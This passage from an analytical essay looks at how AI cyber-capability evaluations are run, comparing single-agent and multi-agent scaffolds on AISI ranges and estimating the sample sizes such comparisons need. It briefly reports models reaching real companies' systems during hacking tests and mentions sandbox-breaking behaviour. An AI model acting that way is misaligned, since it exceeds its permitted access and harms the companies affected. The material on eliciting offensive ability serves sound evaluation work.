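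No model had completed the range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range within weeks of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 in 10. The table also includes two harder ranges.

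| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
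| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so the rise from three to six completions could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, which the first version had failed to complete.

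Larger token budgets helped every model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the average number of completed steps was still rising at that limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's other hacking tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows faster than the length of the task. A task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. At that rate, a 20-hour task would need very roughly a hundred million, so the limit may have ended some attempts that would have succeeded.

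On The Last Ones, the models could still make good use of a larger budget, so they had not reached the point where a team is most attractive. A team might have used the same 100 million tokens better or worse, but AISI's results don't include that comparison.

AISI's two posts also don't specify whether one or several model instances worked on the range. AISI describes the scaffold for its shorter tasks as simple and says that stronger scaffolds would get better results from the models. It most likely used a similar single agent on the range, since it wants results that it can compare across models, but the conclusions below depend on this assumption.

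### Success on a hardened network

In December 2026, AISI published its results for Zero Energy, which is closer to a well-run company network. Its three sections have separate accounts, its internal traffic is encrypted, and software detects attacks automatically. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its builders also left no deliberate route to the goal, unlike those of The Last Ones, so the models had to find their own.

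Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to AISI, both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned on different systems. If a single agent did this, it kept track of its findings over a far longer run than any of the puzzles required, which counts against the idea that long attacks need a planner with sub-agents to preserve what earlier steps revealed.

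The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal services without first taking over an outer machine. The network was also small, and Peng and colleagues caution that even the best multi-machine tests are too small and too static to support conclusions about large companies.

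If AISI used a single agent, a team could raise the success rate on The Last Ones by up to 40 percentage points with the newer Mythos Preview and 70 with GPT-5.5. On Zero Energy, a team could not improve on the two Astra models' results, at least among completed runs, because all of those succeeded. It could add up to 100 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. An assessor would most want to know whether a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents would also have failed or would have succeeded months before a single agent could.

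AISI says that changes such as better scaffolding, larger budgets and human guidance could raise the models' results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Where the success rate can't rise any further, a better scaffold could still save time or money.

Speed may be the advantage that teams of agents keep longest. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, which would give alert defenders almost two days to notice the attack. Some of that time must have gone into steps that depended on earlier ones, which extra agents can't speed up, and some into examining services and testing ideas, which several agents could have divided among themselves. If half of the work could be divided, four agents could at best cut the run to about 27 hours. On a network of 8,000 machines, where far more of the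 work is search, they could save a larger share of the time.

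## What capability assessments should do

Testing a model only as a single agent saves the cost of building and running a multi-agent team, but it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model. That underestimate can lead a company to release the model with too few safeguards, which is a more serious mistake than spending money to test a team that adds nothing.

Evaluators can't rely on other tests to catch the mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out that a model has a harmful capability. It describes several ways to get closer to a model's full ability, such as removing its refusals, giving it tools and making small changes to its internals. Running the model in a better scaffold is another way to do this.

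### Three policies

An assessor could stop using multi-agent scaffolds, run the same one with every new model, or search for a good scaffold for each new model.

The best argument for dropping multi-agent teams from assessments is that the money could achieve more elsewhere. AISI got models to solve more of its hacking tasks by raising the token limit, without changing the structure. Every extra run also carries some risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests, because test environments that were meant to be isolated had been connected to the internet by mistake. But if assessors stop testing teams, they could miss something that a team can do and a single agent can't, and nobody would find out until an attacker tried it.

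An assessor who tests every model with the same team of agents can compare the results over time. If the team's lead over a single agent stays near zero for several models and then jumps, the assessor learns with little effort that something has changed. But an unchanged team becomes outdated, because its prompts and limits suit the models its designers had. CTFSOLVER's turn limit, for example, stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro after it had already found a weakness. A team can lose its lead because it is outdated, and an assessor could mistake this for evidence that teams in general no longer help.

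Searching for a new scaffold for each model comes closest to what a determined attacker would do. *Self-Harness* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own scaffolds, argues that good scaffold design is specific to each model because models behave differently. But searching is expensive and can overstate a model's ability. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each solves 50 of 100 tasks on average. If their results vary independently, the best of the ten will typically score about 58 by luck alone. An assessor therefore has to choose the scaffold using one set of tasks and test it on another.

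### METR's comparison of scaffolds

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published evidence that favours simple scaffolds. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Critics had suspected that METR's own scaffolds made models look weaker than they would in products such as Claude Code and Codex.

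METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a single agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. Its other scaffold, Triframe, is a kind of team. Before each action, one model instance gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs the highest-rated action.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

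METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon hardly changed. In some runs, the products' usual behavior seemed to hurt the results. GPT-5 in Codex offered further help though there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan before it identified its solution as poor.

These results suggest that an assessor doesn't need a commercial product to get good performance from a model. In preliminary tests, though, Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so an assessor who used only one of the two would have underestimated one of the models. The results are weaker evidence about teams of agents, and most of the tasks were general ones, such as programming, rather than hacking.

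The choice of scaffold may once have mattered more. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, METR found in 2024 that elicitation quality mattered much more than model version on some tasks. But METR was then comparing weak elicitation with strong, whereas its newer test compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good.

### What assessors do now

Anthropic describes it as standard for the main developers and institutes to run hacking tests without the safeguards that accompany released models, so a refusal is less likely to hide an ability. Assessors also give models repeated attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, the 2025 paper by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, compares several published assessments. OpenAI allowed its o3 and o4-mini models 12 attempts per task, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. The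 British and American AI institutes allowed OpenAI's o1 10 attempts of up to 100 steps each. None of these assessments let the agent improve its prompt or workflow between attempts.

Anthropic already tests teams of agents on tasks other than hacking. Its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives separate single-agent and multi-agent results for BrowseComp, a web research test, with a multi-agent score of 86.57%. Its card for Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among the model's general capability tests. Reporting separate single-agent and multi-agent results for hacking tests would show the multi-agent advantage for each new model, but the summary of hacking results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 does not separate them.

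AISI's simple scaffold for its shorter tasks works well for comparing models, because every model gets the same software. Vals AI, which publishes model rankings, similarly runs models in a minimal scaffold called mini-swe-agent for its tests on software vulnerabilities. But even a fair ranking can underestimate every model's ability.

When two models have close scores, their ranking can depend on the scaffold. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. A multi-agent scaffold that raised Mythos Preview's score by 3 points more than GPT-5.5's would reverse that order.

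Some of the tests are also too easy to show whether a team helps. Anthropic runs 35 of the 40 challenges in Zhang and colleagues' Cybench. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview succeeded in all of theirs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports results on newer tests instead, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### What a small budget can add

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The agent solved 58% of 36 test puzzles from InterCode-CTF in a single attempt of up to 20 steps. Rewriting the prompt after each failure raised this by more than 40% within the budget, which works out to at least 81%.

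The budget allowed up to 15 such attempts, or 33 with the original prompt. Improving the agent's workflow took much more processor time, because the researchers had to test each new version on a separate set of puzzles. Each round took about two hours, so the budget allowed only about three rounds. The search found better workflows, but their results varied widely.

The 40% gain includes the benefit of extra attempts, since the baseline had only one. It also depends on being able to start again, which a real target may not allow. For example, if a login page locks an account after several failures, an attacker would have to improve the agent elsewhere and then succeed on the first try. The model is also old and weak by 2026 standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

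Wei and colleagues left out teams to isolate what a single agent could gain. Their results show that an assessor who runs a fixed agent once can miss a large, cheap improvement, but they don't show that a team is necessary.

### Automated scaffold search

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a better hacking scaffold. The system starts with a minimal single agent. After a failed run, a model summarises the record, diagnoses what went wrong and scores the progress from 0 to 100. It then rewrites up to four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for using the command line, the way the scaffold filters output, and a library of techniques. The system develops several variants of the most promising versions, with at most 16 runs per target.

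The researchers tested four open models on university-level puzzles, penetration-testing exercises and real web vulnerabilities. They ran the web vulnerability tests both with and without a description of the vulnerability. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of model and test.

| Scaffold | Attempts per target | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | 1 | 21.4% |
| Minimal agent | 4 | 28.0% |
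| Minimal agent | 16 | 29.5% |
| Published single agents | 4 | 24.2% |
| Published teams | 4 | 27.7% |
| CyberEvolver | Up to 16 | 43.0% |

CyberEvolver's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than that of 16 attempts by the agent it started from, and it used 17.5% fewer tokens on average. Every version it tried was a single agent. An assessment that leaves out the published multi-agent teams and tests only a single agent could therefore greatly understate a model's capability if that agent is fixed.

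The published teams beat the published single agents in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the minimal agent did as well as the teams on average when it had the same number of attempts. Results varied widely between teams. On the penetration-testing exercises, one team, VulnBot, averaged 29.5% and the minimal agent 43.7%. On the web vulnerabilities without a description, another team, T-Agent, averaged 23.8% and the minimal agent 16.6%. An assessor's conclusion about whether teams help would therefore have depended on which of these two they had kept as the fixed team. The teams also ran with their own default limits, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of team structure from the effect of budget.

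Part of CyberEvolver's gain may come from remembering what failed on a target rather than from a better scaffold. Fan and colleagues partly tested this by letting an agent keep written notes on each target over 16 attempts. With Kimi K2.5, the notes raised success on the puzzles from 39.6% to 43.2%, compared with 54.7% for CyberEvolver. On the penetration-testing exercises, the agent did worse with notes than in the same number of plain attempts.

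Automated search has done less well on general command-line tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each method a budget of five attempts on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows average success for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the model had to judge its own work. In the last column, it could check its answers with the benchmark's tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

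| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Simple repetition or revision beat the scaffold search in both settings. Without the tests, rewriting one scaffold for all tasks lowered GPT-5.4's success from 75.3% to 69.7%. However, Wang and colleagues found that the search helped in long, unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions, rewriting the scaffold produced a score 80% higher than revising attempts under the same budget.

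Wang and colleagues attribute that gain partly to detailed feedback, since a game shows how far a player has progressed. A hacking puzzle usually shows only whether the flag is right, but an attack on a network has many intermediate steps, such as taking over the next machine. Scaffold search may therefore be more useful on cyber ranges than on puzzles, although neither study tested this.

A search can also produce a scaffold that is worse than one anyone can download. GCAI, one of the scaffolds that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared, came from a loop in which a model repeatedly rewrote the scaffold's code, keeping only changes that improved the score on training challenges. It still solved a third fewer challenges than Claude Code or Codex. An assessor who searches should therefore include the best existing coding agents among the candidates.

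### Whose scaffold to imitate

The right scaffold also depends on the attacker. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, tested what someone with no security knowledge could do. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours to work on a set of CTFs with help from chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

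The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when programs stopped responding. Both the models and the software had changed since the earlier study, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

To estimate what a novice could do, an assessor should use the best coding agent that anyone can install. A novice is unlikely to build a team of agents, but may get one anyway, because some coding agents can start sub-agents. The assessor should leave that feature on.

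Skilled attackers may have better scaffolds than assessors do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares Claude Code and two public hacking frameworks with the private agent of a top team in a November 2025 competition for AI agents. The researchers couldn't download that agent, so they asked the team to run it on their challenges. Assessors could do the same to learn how far their own scaffolds lag behind, and the owners wouldn't have to reveal their code.

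The best-funded attackers could also run much larger teams of agents than any in the published hacking tests. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic used about 1,000 agents to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. Hacking often can't be divided, as this work can, into parts that software can verify one by one, but the example is still a reason not to assume that strong models have no use for teams. Assessments can therefore reasonably use a single coding agent to represent a novice attacker, but not a government.

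### A test for dropping team structures

Before an assessor stops testing multi-agent teams, they should set a margin, the largest multi-agent advantage that would be acceptable to miss. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call any gap they find small. Researchers already set out their plans in advance for some scaffold comparisons, such as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which covers general tasks.

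With a margin of 5 points, the assessor could drop the team if the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage lay below 5. A lack of statistical significance is not enough. With GPT-5, VulnBot led AutoPT by 5 points on 104 web challenges, with an unpaired interval from about −8 to +18. That difference is not significant, but the team's advantage could still be well above 5 points.

A non-significant result can also come with a narrow interval. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), a paper on automated scaffold improvement, reports an equal-budget test in which the improved scaffold completed 65.7% of simulated household tasks and the original completed 64.2%. Only four tasks were completed by one scaffold and not the other, three of them by the improved scaffold. The percentages imply about 134 tasks, which gives an approximate interval of −1 to +4 percentage points for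 the gain. The improved scaffold might be no better than the original, but the interval shows that a gain of more than 5 points is unlikely, which the p-value of 0.62 does not.

Both scaffolds should attempt the same tasks with the same tools, and each run should start with a fresh copy of the target. In the RAND tests, one model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on a target. In a comparison of scaffolds, this would favour whichever one ran second.

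The assessor should run the test with both equal and unequal budgets. In the unequal test, the team may spend as much as a plausible attacker would, and the single agent gets as many attempts as it can use. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and publishing evidence that they have stopped. If the team's success rate levels off higher than the single agent's, the assessor should keep the team in the assessment, even if it does worse at equal budgets.

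One set of runs can cover many budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* counts a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the agent solved it within that budget. This gives a curve of scores across budgets instead of a single score. METR drew a similar curve with budgets measured in tokens. The scores at low budgets are approximate, because an agent told it has a large budget may work differently from one that isn't.

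Finally, the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. If the single agent solves 96% of them, the team can score at most 4 points higher, which is within a 5-point margin, even if it might help much more on harder tasks. Tasks that the single agent solves 20% to 80% of the time would leave room for a difference in either direction.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose that only the team solves 12.5% of the tasks and only the single agent solves 7.5%. They disagree on 20% of the tasks, and the team leads by 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this lead at the usual 5% significance level, the lead must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Using the standard error for paired results, the number of tasks required is

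n = 2.80² × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 620.

The next table gives the number for other gaps and rates of disagreement.

| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 |
| 3 points | 864 | 1,736 | 2,608 |

Most hacking test sets have far fewer than 620 tasks. Cybench, XBOW and NYU CTF Bench have 344 tasks combined. If two systems get different results on 20% of tasks, Cybench could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 18 points, XBOW 12 and NYU CTF Bench 9.

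Showing that a team is unnecessary takes at least as many tasks. If the team truly adds nothing, an assessor needs about 630 tasks for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies below 5 points. If the team adds 2 points, which is still within the margin, the assessor needs about 1,740.

Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. If half of the variance comes from luck within individual runs, running both sides five times on every task reduces the requirement from 620 tasks to about 370 but raises the total from 1,240 runs to 3,700.

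Larger test sets exist for parts of the problem. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test covers 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, enough to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points between two systems whose outcomes differ on 20% of them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, so a team running Mythos 5.2 could add at most 10.4 points. The test measures only whether a model can find vulnerabilities, not whether it can carry out a whole attack.

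For networks, the RangeFactory set is the most promising, since even the best model tested on it completed only a little over half of its runs. The set could detect a gap of about 7 points if each of the 287 attack chains is counted only once, because the four versions of each chain are closely related. Running a multi-agent team on it would fill one of the largest holes in the evidence.

This approach is impractical for the longest ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so 1,240 similar runs would cost about $208,000, and nobody has 620 such ranges. An assessor would have to run a few ranges repeatedly. If a single agent fails a range ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. But if a team of agents then succeeds even once, the assessor knows that the model can complete the attack, even if the difference between the team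 and the single agent isn't statistically significant.

### When to test and when to test again

Whether the multi-agent advantage matters depends on how close a model is to a danger threshold. Let s be the single agent's success rate, θ the rate at which the assessor would require stronger safeguards, and g the largest gain from a team that seems plausible. A team could change the decision only if

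s < θ ≤ s + g.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a team might add 15 points. A model that scores 20% as a single agent stays below the threshold even with a team. A model that scores 55% has already crossed it, so the safeguards are necessary regardless of what a team would add. For a model that scores 42%, the decision depends on how much a team adds. The assessor should also allow for sampling error in the single-agent score s, since a measured 30% on 100 tasks could be a true 39%.

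The weak point of this rule is g, because it has to come from earlier comparisons with other models. An assessor should choose a generous value, particularly for networks, where there are few comparisons.

The rule also needs a stated threshold, and developers don't always provide one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's latest system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that scores on the biological tests keep rising without any indication of which score would have triggered stricter measures. A hacking assessment without a stated threshold has the same problem. An assessor could use a milestone, such as completing a particular range without help, instead of a percentage.

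A model can be over one threshold and near another. Anthropic already releases Opus 5.5 with safeguards against hacking, so testing it in a multi-agent team would probably not change that decision. But Anthropic also says it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. Leaving out the team test would matter most for claims like this one, about what a model can't do.

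Even after a team has failed to show an advantage, some events should prompt a new test:

- A developer releases a model that it has trained to manage sub-agents.
- Someone reports a team that beats a good single agent by more than the margin, using the same model and a similar budget.
- The assessor moves to longer tasks or larger networks, because a result on web puzzles says little about either.
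- Prices fall far enough that attackers can afford much larger teams.
- A new model's single-agent score comes within g of the threshold.

Between full tests, an assessor could run one current team and one good coding agent on about 100 tasks of medium difficulty with each new model. If the two got different results on 20% of tasks, this check would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more. That isn't sensitive enough to justify dropping teams from assessments, but it is enough to flag a large gap. The assessor should switch to a new team whenever a clearly better one becomes available, and run the old and new teams once on the same model so that the effect of changing teams isn't mistaken for a change in the model.
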